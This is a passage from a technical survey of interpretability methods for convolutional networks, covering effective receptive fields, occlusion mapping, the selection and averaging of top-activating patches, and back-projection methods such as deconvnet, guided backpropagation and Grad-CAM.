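| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96.1, 97.2 | 51% |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 64.8, 62.2 | 21% |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60.1, 60.7 | 18% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 60.6, 58.7 | 17% |

The theoretical width more than triples from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, while the effective width stays the same. The $\sqrt n$ rule fails here, plausibly because of the shortcut connections, though Kim, Choi and colleagues did not test this. In ResNet-34, influence falls only by half between the centre and the edge. The Gaussian fits this network worst of all ($R^2=0.79$), so its figures are rough, but they do not justify cropping a last-layer patch to the middle of the photograph. The figures are also averages over all channels, and a single channel may depend on a much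 smaller area.

### Networks with very large filters

Some recent convolutional networks use much wider filters. *UniConvNet* (Wang and Xi, 2025) lists designs with filters of 31 × 31 (RepLKNet), 51 × 51 (SLaK, which builds them from narrow strips) and 101 × 101 (PeLK). One uniform filter of width 31 has a standard deviation of 8.9 pixels, while fifteen uniform filters of width 3 have the same theoretical field of 31 pixels but a standard deviation of only 3.2. The wide filter's profile also need not be Gaussian, because the central limit theorem applies only over many layers and a single filter can take any shape that training gives it.

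The gradient maps in *UniConvNet* fit this pattern. ResNet-101 has a small region that fades smoothly from the centre. SLaK and UniRepLKNet, another large-filter design, have wider regions without the smooth decline. Wang and Xi describe strong influence at odd positions, or similar influence at different distances. They argue that the decline is useful in itself, and designed a network around filters of 7, 9 and 11 pixels to preserve it. With about 15 million weights, this network reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 81.8% for a version with filters of 27, 29 and 31. That supports their choice of filters more than their explanation, since changing the filters also alters the computation in other ways. In networks without this smooth decline, the centre of the patch is a poorer guess at the preferred stimulus, and one has to measure the region.

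Published figures for large filters need some care. *MKSNet* (2025) cites comparisons in which RepLKNet has a significantly larger effective field than ResNet, but gives no widths. In *WBMM*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a receptive field 7.8 times larger per layer. This figure compares theoretical sizes, since it is the ratio of the areas of a 14 × 14 window and a 5 × 5 one (196 to 25). *UCAN* (2026), like Le and Borji, uses "effective receptive field" for the result of the size formula.

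### Measuring the region by covering it

A more direct way to find out which pixels matter is to cover part of an image and see whether the unit's activation changes. Zhou and colleagues did this for two networks of the AlexNet type, one trained to recognise scenes and the other to recognise objects. (They used the resulting regions to help people label what each channel detects.) The procedure runs as follows:

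1. Run 200,000 photographs, about half of scenes and half of objects, through the network and keep those with the highest activations for the channel.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each chosen photograph, each with one 11 × 11 square of random pixels pasted over it. The square moves in steps of 3 pixels until it has visited the whole image.
3. Run all the copies through the network and record how far each activation departs from that of the original. These differences, placed where the square was, form a discrepancy map.
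4. Shift each map so that the unit with the highest activation in that photograph lies at the centre, then average the maps.

The third step shows which parts of one photograph the unit depends on, and the fourth gives the channel's empirical receptive field. Because the maps are centred on the unit rather than on their own peaks, averaging them preserves any consistent preference for one side of the field.

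Zhou and colleagues report the side length of a square region, in pixels. The last column below gives four standard deviations, calculated with the formula for networks with strides, again treating pooling as averaging.

| Layer | Theoretical | Scene network | Object network | 4σ, uniform filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 18 |
| Pooling 2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 55 |
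| Convolution 3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 76 |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 92 |
| Pooling 5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 118 |

At the final pooling layer, the empirical field of the scene network covers about 14% of the theoretical area. From the second pooling layer on, the measured width stays between 61% and 68% of four standard deviations, so the region grows with depth roughly as the Gaussian argument predicts. The exact percentage means little, because any width depends on the cutoff chosen for the edge of the region. The two networks have the same layout and differ only in their training data, and their average field sizes agree to within 2 pixels, so the layout evidently determines most of the average. It doesn't determine the size for each channel, since sizes in the final layer have a spread of about 20 pixels.

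The figure for the first pooling layer is less informative. An 11-pixel square is more than half as wide as the field, and it changes the activation even when only its edge overlaps a sensitive pixel. This blurs the map and can hide an insensitive border. In *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fu (2023) instead scales the square to a tenth of the field's theoretical width and moves it by half its own width. For a field 195 pixels wide, this takes about 400 copies of each patch, which also requires far less computation than 5,000 copies.

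### Why the two measures can differ

Averaged gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, often over images chosen without regard to the unit. Occlusion measures the effect of a large change to an image that strongly activates the unit. For a channel that responds to wheels, the average gradient may cover every place where evidence of a wheel could affect the channel, while occluding parts of a particular photograph locates the wheel in it. Occlusion therefore fits better with preferred stimuli, which come from the same strongly activating images.

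Occlusion can also mislead. If two values in a max-pooling block tie for the maximum, covering the pixels behind either one leaves the maximum unchanged. Both sets of pixels then look irrelevant, although covering them together would lower the activation. The result also depends on what covers the pixels. Fu points out that a square of random pixels contains fine texture, so it may hardly affect a unit that responds to fine texture. A plain grey square would avoid that problem, but it adds four straight edges, which could activate an edge detector.

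Gradients also lose information because a unit whose ReLU outputs zero has no gradient, and because positive and negative gradients can cancel in an average. Setting the negative gradients to zero prevents the cancellation but discards the pixels that inhibit the unit. For example, Fu describes a channel in AlexNet's second convolutional layer that responds to bright objects on the left of its field, somewhat above the middle, and is suppressed by objects in the centre. A Gaussian for the whole layer would put the peak of influence at the centre, which is wrong for this channel. Other channels in Fu's maps have fields that split into separate islands, so they have no clear centre.

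### Cropping and masking

The theoretical receptive field is still the right crop for a preferred stimulus, but viewers should not assume that the whole patch matters. In the final pooling layer of the scene network, about 86% of an average patch lies outside the empirical field, and a striking object there may have had nothing to do with the activation. Dimming this area keeps the context visible and makes viewers less likely to misread it. In the first pooling layer, the theoretical and empirical fields are nearly the same size, so dimming would be pointless.

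A mask made from a single photograph's discrepancy map is more precise than one made from the channel's average map, because averaging blurs together photographs whose decisive details are in different places. But making such masks for 100 photographs in each of 256 channels, at 5,000 copies per photograph, takes 128 million runs of the network. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by enlarging the channel's activation map to the size of the picture and blacking out everything below an adjustable threshold. This needs only one run per photograph, but it shows where the channel's units are active, not which pixels made them active. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, adjacent units are 16 pixels apart but each draws on a region about 130 pixels wide, so a tight outline from this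 method is less precise than it looks.

One can test any mask by filling the area outside it with the average colour of the photographs and running the image through the network again. If the activation stays close to its original value, the visible part is enough to excite the unit. If it drops, either the hidden part contributed or the mask's artificial edge disturbed the unit. Repeating the test with a softer edge helps to tell which.

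## Choosing the patches and showing them

Once a program knows a layer's effective stride, effective padding and receptive-field size, it can cut out the patch behind any activation. It still has to choose which activations to look at. For one channel, the usual procedure is this:

1. Run each image through the network in inference mode and read out the channel's map of activations.
2. Keep the highest value on the map, along with the name of the image and the row and column of the unit that produced it.
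3. Sort these records by activation, from high to low, and keep the first $k$.
4. Crop each of the $k$ images to the receptive field of the recorded unit.

Image $x$ therefore gets the score $s_c(x)=\max_{p,q}a_c(p,q)$. One pass over the images is enough to score every channel in the network, because each forward run computes all the maps. For the 64 channels of layer 7 in ResNet-34 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, step 2 produces 3.2 million short records. If a channel's highest activation across all images is zero, the channel never responded, and its "preferred" patches are taken from whichever files came first.

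### Which images and which positions

The images can come from the training set or from photographs not used in training. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, use both. They take the top patches for the finished network from the ImageNet validation set, but to follow features during training they use the strongest activation among all 1.3 million training images. The training set contains more extreme examples, since nine images are the top 0.018% of the 50,000 validation images but the top 0.0007% of 1.3 million. But training fitted the weights to those images, so a channel may respond to a peculiarity of one of them. Held-out images are therefore safer for finding out what a channel detects in new photographs.

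Keeping one position per image prevents near-duplicates. Adjacent units have almost the same receptive field, so a wheel that excites one unit usually excites its neighbours too, and the top nine patches could all show the same wheel. But this rule also excludes the car's second wheel. With 50,000 photographs this hardly matters, but with a few hundred it might. One compromise is to accept several crops from an image if their receptive fields do not overlap.

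One can also rank the patches of a single fixed unit, as Kobayashi and Shouno do in their notation. Each photograph then supplies one patch, always from the same window. The whole channel of layer 7 supplies 3,136 per photograph, or about 157 million overlapping patches from 50,000 photographs, so it is better for finding extreme stimuli. A fixed unit is better for averages, because every photograph contributes in the same way. A unit in the middle of the map avoids the padding, but photographers tend to put their subject there, so its patches contain more subjects and less background than those of other units.

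A high-contrast patch can outrank one whose shape fits the filter better. For example, the 3 × 3 edge filter from the first section has −1 in its left column and 1 in its right. A faint vertical line of three pixels, each with value 0.3, under the right column gives 0.9. A single pixel with value 1 in the same column gives 1, so it ranks higher than the line. If we scale both patches so that their squared pixel values sum to 1, the line gives 1.73 and the single pixel still gives 1.

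*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, removes this advantage before ranking. It scales 1.2 million ImageNet images to the same norm (the square root of that sum of squares) within each neuron's receptive field, then screens them with a model that predicts the neuron's response. Doing this for a whole channel of a network takes a lot of computation, because every window must be scaled and run separately. Rescaling and re-ranking only the few hundred best patches would take less. However, if a channel does detect high contrast, equalising the contrast hides that preference.

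### Maximum or mean

Some studies score an image by the mean of the channel's map instead of its maximum, and the two can disagree. Suppose a channel has only four units and produces these activations:

| Image | Activations | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 2.25 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Image A ranks higher by maximum and image B by mean. If the channel responds to wheels, A might show one perfect wheel and B a row of mediocre ones. The two rankings differ more when the map is larger. In layer 7, a single activation of 9 among 3,135 zeros gives a mean of only 0.003. A small object therefore hardly affects the mean, and the top images by mean are mostly close-ups and textures that cover the whole photograph.

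The mean of a channel's activation map has no position, so it doesn't identify a patch to crop, and the maximum is therefore the right score for preferred stimuli in the sense used here. The mean makes more sense for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, because the classification layer receives only the average of each map. Two studies that use different scores can show different top images for the same channel without either being wrong.

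### How many patches

Papers differ in how many patches they show. Krishnan and Ramanan (2016), in *Tinkering Under the Hood*, show the top 6 patches per channel, Zeiler and Fergus the top 9, and Kobayashi and Shouno the top 16. Rafegas and colleagues use up to 100. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, describes the top 9 as common practice but warns that they may show only one of several kinds of feature a unit prefers.

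If a tenth of a channel's strongest patches show a second kind of thing, scattered at random through the ranking, the chance that a display of $k$ patches misses it completely is $0.9^k$. That is 39% for 9 patches, 19% for 16, 0.2% for 60 and 0.003% for 100. If the second kind excites the channel a little less than the first, its patches rank lower and the chance of missing it is higher.

How many of the top-ranked patches are worth using depends on how quickly the activations fall. Rafegas and colleagues plotted the activations of the 400 highest-ranked images for a selection of channels. Some curves stay almost flat, so the patches at ranks 9 and 100 excite the channel about equally and their order means little. Others drop steeply after the first few images, so the patch at rank 100 may be a poor example. Rafegas and colleagues therefore take at most 100 crops, each with an activation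 above 70% of the channel's maximum. Printing the activation next to each patch lets viewers judge how good an example it is.

### The rest of the activation range

Even 100 patches come from the extreme end of the range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect on the network this end accounts for. They switched off the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time by setting their activations to zero. For every image in the ImageNet validation set, they recorded the change in accuracy and in the loss (the error measure that training minimises), each as a fraction of the network's total, and combined the two into an impact $I_c(x)$. With the images in descending order of the channel's mean activation, the share of the top fraction $\beta$ of the dataset $D$ is

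$$
TI_c(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta|D|}|I_c(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x\in D}|I_c(x)|}.
$$

Averaged over channels, the shares were:

| Images with the highest activations | First convolution | Last stage | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

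The top 100 images account for only 1.5% of the effect, though that is more than seven times what they would account for if all images counted equally. The top patches would still describe the whole range well if the images further down showed weaker versions of the same thing, so one has to check what those lower-ranked images contain.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces a method for labelling channels automatically, shows random samples from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images for the most interpretable channels in one layer of a ResNet-18 and one layer of a ResNet-50. The labels fit the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the wider samples are only loosely related to them. The paper's explanation is that the dataset does not contain enough images of each concept. This is true of ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so the top 0.1% is 50 images.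 A perfect detector of one class would have all of that class's images in its top 0.1%, and the images ranked below them would show other things. A change in content further down the ranking therefore does not prove that a channel has a second preference.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) covered the whole range of activations more systematically. The researchers worked mainly with the last layer of a ResNet-18 and with ADE20k, a set of photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. They sorted each channel's non-zero activations into five clusters, from weak to strong. For each cluster, they then searched for the combination of up to three labels, such as "black or blue or sky", whose outlined regions best matched the places where the activation fell in that cluster.

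In the weakest cluster, 93% of 128 randomly chosen channels got the kind of labels the search also produces for an untrained network, mostly colours and very common things. La Rosa and colleagues call these activations unspecialised. Their share was 37% in the second cluster, 1% in the third and zero in the two strongest. The weakest cluster also had the best overlap score, 0.27 against 0.09 for the strongest, but only because such broad labels cover a large part of every photograph, so a high score here is not evidence that a label is meaningful. Between the weakest and strongest clusters, labels often became more specific as the activation rose. For example, one channel responded to streets throughout, but in increasingly specific settings.

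For other channels the labels changed completely. One was labelled windmills, closets and amusement parks in different parts of its range. La Rosa and colleagues counted about 85% of the channels as responding to unrelated things somewhere in the range, while an earlier study that looked only at the top of the range had found 31%. They caution that such judgements are subjective. Some increase was also to be expected because their criterion is stricter, requiring five related labels for a channel to count as consistent.

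The images that activate a unit least can be informative too. *Letting the neural code speak* collects them along with the most activating ones, because many visual neurons fire at a raised baseline rate and particular features push them below it. This doesn't work for an artificial channel after a ReLU, which turns all negative values into zero. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer without a ReLU, in a DenseNet-161. The cluster of activations around zero was unspecialised in 95% of cases, but the most negative cluster in only 5%, so strongly negative values were about as selective as strongly positive ones. To see what suppresses a channel, one can rank the values before the ReLU in ascending order and crop the patches as usual.

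The display can cover much of this if it also shows, next to the top patches, a few drawn at random from the top 1%, the top 10% and around the median.

### What the dataset leaves out

A ranking finds only what the dataset contains. One can test how much this matters by keeping the network and changing the images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) did this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, running a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes on 19,733 images from ADE20k and on 10,103 from Pascal, another labelled collection. Each time, they labelled the channels with Network Dissection, which picks the concept whose outlined regions overlap most with a channel's strongest 0.5% of activations.

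Of the 123 channels that received a label from both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 got very different labels according to the main text, and 69 according to the supplement. Channel 239 was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The two collections contain very different images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, and a "bedroom" in Pascal is often a close view of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k shows the whole room.

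Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether these channels respond to both things, and largely ruled it out because only 7 of the 69 reached the usual overlap threshold for both labels. That check is weaker than it looks, because a channel scores zero for anything that a collection lacks or calls by another name. Pascal's "bus", for example, is "autobus" in ADE20k. The labelling method may also exaggerate the disagreement, since it must choose from a fixed list of names, whereas someone looking at the patches might notice a colour or shape that the pool tables and the horses share. Still, a viewer with only one of the two collections would see only half of this evidence.

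Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a more striking case in the language model BERT. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they took the ten sentences that most strongly activated a unit from each of four collections of text. For unit 221 of the final layer, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described a historical event, and those from novels described people pulling things out of bags and pockets. Across 25 randomly chosen units, they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

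Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences by random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the units in a layer of BERT. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of these top-ten lists, compared with 80% for single units and 14% for random sets of sentences. So a consistent top ten does not show that a unit is special. They explain the result partly by BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together, so that the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be alike. A convolutional network may behave differently, which can be tested by ranking patches by random weighted sums of its channels.

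Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend images similar to the training data. The network learned from such images, so they show how the channel normally responds. A second, different collection tests whether a label also holds for other kinds of images. Patches from both collections should be shown with their activations, on a common scale. If the best horse patch in the first collection reaches 12 and the best pool table patch in the second reaches only 3, the pool table is probably just the closest match in that collection.

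### Grids and maps of patches

The simplest display is a grid of patches in order of rank, which shows their variety well. If the patches contain dogs of different breeds in different poses, viewers can see at once that the channel ignores breed and pose. All patches in a grid should have the same magnification, and the program should not stretch the contrast of each one separately, or a faint edge will look like a strong one. Rafegas and colleagues enlarge patches from all layers to a common size, which makes them easy to read but hides a twentyfold difference in width unless a caption gives the true size.

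A grid of several hundred patches is hard to take in, so Krishnan and Ramanan arrange them on a map instead. A unit in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet receives $3\times3\times256=2{,}304$ numbers from the layer below, so each patch is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A ranking by activation places the patches along a single line through this space and discards every other difference between them, even though two patches can have the same activation for quite different reasons.

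Krishnan and Ramanan project the points onto a plane to recover some of these differences, using either principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the points vary most, or t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together. For one channel in the fifth layer, the map separated bird heads by the direction they faced. For another, it showed groups that looked like keyboards, cruise ships and text. Distances between groups on a t-SNE map are not reliable, so the map is best used to find groups, each of which can then be shown as a small grid.

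### Averaging the patches

An average shows what the patches have in common. Kobayashi and Shouno average every patch that gives unit $i$ a positive activation:

$$
\bar x^{\,i}=\frac1N\sum_{x\in X^+}x[r_i],\qquad X^+=\{x\in X: f_i(x[r_i])>0\},
$$

where $X$ is the set of validation images and $N$ is the number of images in $X^+$. They call the result the mean preferred stimulus image. It can reveal a pattern that a grid hides: in layer 7 of ResNet-34, the top 16 patches of one channel looked inconsistent, while the mean had a recognisable feature in the centre. But they concede that such means show only broad tendencies.

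Rafegas and colleagues compute a *neuron feature* from the strongest crops only:

$$
NF=\frac1{N_{\max}}\sum_{j}w_jI_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{a_j}{a_{\max}},
$$

where $I_j$ is the $j$-th crop, $a_j$ its activation, $a_{\max}$ the highest activation for any image, and $N_{\max}=100$. Only crops with $w_j$ above 0.7 enter the sum. If just 20 crops qualify, dividing by 100 makes the picture much too dark, so a program should divide by the sum of the weights instead.

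Suppose five patches give activations of 10, 8, 7.5, 6 and 0.5. The mean preferred stimulus image weights all five equally, including the last, which barely excites the unit. The neuron feature uses only the first three, with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.75. No weight can fall below 0.7, so the two averages differ mainly in which patches they include. Including all the patches is a problem when a unit has a positive activation for every image, because its mean preferred stimulus image is then the average of the whole dataset, whatever the unit detects.

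Some neuron features show a clear dog's face or flower, while others are blurred. Rafegas and colleagues attribute the blur to variety among the crops and speculate that units with blurred features may represent things only in combination with other units. A more ordinary explanation for some of the blur is that a unit can tolerate small shifts in position, for instance because of max pooling. The same face then sits a few pixels higher or lower from crop to crop, and averaging smears its details. A unit that responds to several unrelated things can also have a blurred average, but a reader can tell the two kinds of unit apart by viewing the individual crops in a grid.

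In the worst case the average shows nothing at all. Take a unit that sees two pixels, measured relative to mid-grey, and responds to an edge of either polarity:

$$
f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,x_2-x_1)=|x_1-x_2| .
$$

Both $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ give an activation of 2, but their average is $(0,0)$, a plain grey patch, which gives an activation of 0. Feeding an average back into the network is a quick way to check for this problem. If the average gives a far lower activation than the patches do, it is not a preferred stimulus, even if it looks like one.

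When the pixel values cancel in the average, their products can still show how the pixels are related. For both patches $x_1x_2=-1$, so the average product is −1, which shows that one pixel is bright when the other is dark. For larger patches, the covariance matrix lists the average product for every pair of pixels, and its main directions can be displayed as pictures. Alternatively, one can sort the patches into groups and average each group separately.

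### The spike-triggered average

Physiologists have long used averages of this kind. They show an animal a rapid series of random patterns, record when a cell fires, and average the patterns that came just before a spike. If $y_i$ is the number of spikes after pattern $x_i$, the spike-triggered average is

$$
\frac{\sum_i y_i x_i}{\sum_i y_i}.
$$

Setting $y_i$ to 1 for every positive activation and to 0 otherwise turns this into the mean preferred stimulus image. Using only the relative activations above 0.7 as the $y_i$ gives the neuron feature, apart from its brightness.

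For a cell or unit whose response depends only on a weighted sum $w\cdot x$, one would like the average to recover the weights $w$. It does so without bias only if the stimuli are spherically symmetric, which means that the probability of a pattern depends on its length as a vector and not on its direction. Gaussian white noise, with independent pixels of equal variance, has this property. To see why it helps, split a pattern into a part along $w$ and a part perpendicular to it, and reverse the perpendicular part. The new pattern has the same length, so it is equally likely, and the same weighted sum, so it produces the same response. In the average the perpendicular parts cancel, and only a multiple of $w$ remains. (For the edge unit above, that multiple is zero even with white noise.)

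Photographs are far from symmetric in this sense, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Suppose a unit reads only the first of two pixels, so that $w=(1,0)$, and the pixels have mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. Whenever the first pixel is bright, the second usually is too, and for Gaussian stimuli the average is proportional to

$$
Cw=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.9\end{pmatrix},
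$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the stimuli. The picture shows two bright pixels, although the second has no influence on the unit. Averages of photographs therefore look smoother and wider than the pattern that drives the unit, and they may contain surroundings that merely tend to accompany it, such as sky above a roof.

Multiplying the average by the inverse of $C$ recovers $(1,0)$ in this example. The correction is exact for correlated Gaussian stimuli, but photographs are not Gaussian, and a unit in a deep layer does not respond to a single weighted sum. The correction also amplifies noise in fine detail, where photographs vary least, so in practice one adds a small constant to the diagonal of $C$ before inverting.

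A simpler precaution is to average all the patches from the same window, whatever their activation, and subtract the result from the unit's own average. This removes features that photographs tend to have in that place, such as a bright upper edge, but it doesn't remove the blur caused by correlated pixels.

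## Deconvolution and gradient saliency compared with patches

A cropped patch doesn't show which part of it excited the unit. Occlusion can locate that part, but it needs hundreds or thousands of runs per patch. Back-projection needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, which carries a signal from the unit back through the layers to the pixels. For 100 patches in each of 256 channels, that makes 25,600 backward passes instead of 128 million occlusion runs.

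### Running the network in reverse

The deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus uses the parts of the trained network in reverse order:

1. Run the image through the network and record the position of the maximum in every max-pooling block. These records are the *switches*.
2. In the layer of the chosen unit, set all other activations to zero.
3. Unpool: place each value at the position recorded in its switch and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
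4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: for each remaining value, lay a copy of the filter over the layer below, multiplied by that value, and add up the copies where they overlap. Each sheet of the filter goes to its own channel.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every earlier layer, leaving out step 3 where there is no pooling, until the signal reaches the pixels.

Step 5 amounts to a convolution with the transposed filter, which is the original filter flipped vertically and horizontally. The result only approximates the activity in the layer below, because this operation is not a true inverse.

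The striped image from the first section is a small test case. After convolution and ReLU, each row of the 4 × 4 map is 3, 3, 0, 0, and the pooled value in the top left corner is 3. All four values in its block are tied. If the program records the first one as the maximum, unpooling puts a 3 in that position, rectifying doesn't change it, and filtering replaces it with three times the edge filter. The resulting picture has three rows of −3, 0, 3 in its top left corner and zeros everywhere else. This is an edge that brightens from left to right, which is what the unit detects. Breaking the tie differently would move the edge one pixel right or down, or both.

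Zeiler and Fergus display these projections next to the patches they come from. For one channel in the fifth layer, the top nine patches seem to have little in common, but the projections show the grass in the background rather than the objects in front of it. Someone who saw only the patches would probably have compared the objects, much as Hubel and Wiesel at first paid attention to the dot on their slide rather than the slide's edge.

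To check that their deconvolution projections show what excites a channel, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a few photographs and recorded the total activity of the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the area that appeared in the channel's projection. They concluded that this validated their other projections too.

### Three rules for ReLU

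The deconvnet is closely related to back-propagation. As Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) show in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the two treat convolution and max pooling identically and differ only at ReLU. (Zeiler and Fergus also skip the layers that normalise contrast, which few later networks have.)

Suppose three ReLUs received the inputs (−1, 4, 5) on the way forward, and the signal (2, −3, 1) arrives at them on the way back. What continues downwards depends on the rule:

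| Method | The signal passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the forward input was positive | (0, −3, 1) |
| Deconvnet | the signal itself is positive | (2, 0, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0, 1) |

The first ReLU received −1 and output zero, so the gradient there is zero. The deconvnet still passes the 2 on, which adds a pattern to the picture that this ReLU did not respond to. The second ReLU was active, and its signal of −3 means that increasing its output would lower the chosen unit's activation. The plain gradient keeps the −3, but the other two methods discard it, so they cannot properly represent what inhibits a unit.

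Zeiler and Fergus tried the forward rule, which gives the plain gradient, but the pictures were much less clear. They justify their own rule mainly by noting that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so reconstructed activations should not be negative either.

The deconvnet's rule does not depend on the image, so the deconvnet takes only the overall brightness and the switches from a particular image. Without max pooling, it would draw the same picture, apart from brightness, for every image that excites the unit. For example, the edge unit from the previous section, $f(x_1,x_2)=|x_1-x_2|$, adds two ReLUs, one for each polarity of the edge. For the patch (1, −1), only one of the two is active, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation give (1, −1). The deconvnet sends its signal through both ReLUs, so the two patterns, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), cancel and leave a blank picture.

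Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) ran into a milder form of this problem in *Striving for Simplicity*. Their network used strides instead of max pooling, so the deconvnet had no switches to use. It produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for higher ones. They attribute this to higher units tolerating so much variation that no single pattern can represent what excites them. They proposed guided backpropagation as a remedy, because the forward inputs to the ReLUs tie the picture to a particular image even without switches.

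For a direct comparison, they replaced the strides with 2 × 2 max pooling after training, which made switches available. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. They concede that adding pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, but guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures in a network trained with max pooling. They judged the methods by how the pictures looked, and although a clear picture is easy to interpret, its clarity is not evidence that it shows what excited the unit.

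### Saliency maps of a single image

Simonyan and colleagues use the plain gradient to find out which pixels matter for a class. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score that the network gives image $I$ for class $c$, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Near a particular image $I_0$, the score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights. The saliency of pixel $(i,j)$ is the largest absolute weight among its three colour values:

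$$
M_{ij}=\max_{k\in\{R,G,B\}}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|_{I_0}.
$$

A high value means that a small change to this pixel would change the score a lot. The same formula works for a hidden unit if its activation takes the place of $S_c$. (The measurements of effective receptive fields averaged gradients like these over many images.)

Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to find objects. They treated the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background, then used colour-based segmentation to classify the rest. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on class labels.

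A unit's sensitivity to a pixel differs from that pixel's contribution to the activation, though. For an active unit in the first layer, the gradient is the filter, whatever the patch contains, so a faint edge and a strong one give the same saliency map. A pixel with value zero can be highly salient although it adds nothing to the activation. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives each pixel's contribution in this simple case, and several methods build on that product.

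Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, uses the maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula as

$$
\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k(p,q)},\qquad
G(p,q)=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_k\,a_k(p,q)\Big),
$$

where $a_k$ is the activation map of channel $k$ and $Z$ is the number of positions on it. The average gradient $\alpha_k$ measures how much the channel matters for the class. If a channel with weight 0.5 has an activation of 6 at some position and another with weight −0.2 has an activation of 10, together they add 3 − 2 = 1 to the map there.

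In ResNet-34 the Grad-CAM map has only 7 × 7 cells and is enlarged to the size of the photograph. As with any enlarged activation map, the bright area can be somewhat offset from the pixels responsible. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the result of guided backpropagation.

### What patches and saliency maps each leave out

Adding a third pixel to the edge unit above shows how a ranking of patches differs from a saliency map. Suppose this pixel has no effect on the unit but is bright in nearly every photograph, as sky at the top of a picture often is.

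The strongest patches are then (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Together they show that the unit responds to either polarity, but the third pixel is bright in both, so it is easy to mistake for part of the preference. The gradient for the first patch is (1, −1, 0), which rules out the third pixel but doesn't show that the opposite edge would excite the unit just as much. Computing the gradient for each of the top patches shows both that the unit responds to either polarity and that the third pixel doesn't matter.

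In a real network, a class saliency map also mixes the effects of all channels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, discuss a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. A map for the correct class highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether the network used their colour or their shape. Example images for two of the channels involved narrow this down. The decisive parts of the images are all red for one channel and all black or brown eyes for the other. The examples alone would not have shown that the network relied on these channels for this photograph.

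### Does the picture depend on the unit?

A back-projected picture depends on the unit where the signal starts and on what the program kept from the forward pass, namely the switches and, for the gradient and guided backpropagation, the ReLU masks (records of which ReLUs were active). To test how much each matters, Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, kept the switches and masks from one photograph and changed only the starting point. In AlexNet's last pooling layer and its classification layer, they started in turn from the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, particularly in the deeper layer.

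This applied to the deconvnet, the plain gradient and a combination of the two that is essentially guided backpropagation. The gradient and the combined method picked out the main object in the photograph regardless of which unit Mahendran and Vedaldi chose. When a picture seemed confined to one part of the photograph, this was mostly because of the outline of the unit's receptive field, which is the same for every channel in the layer.

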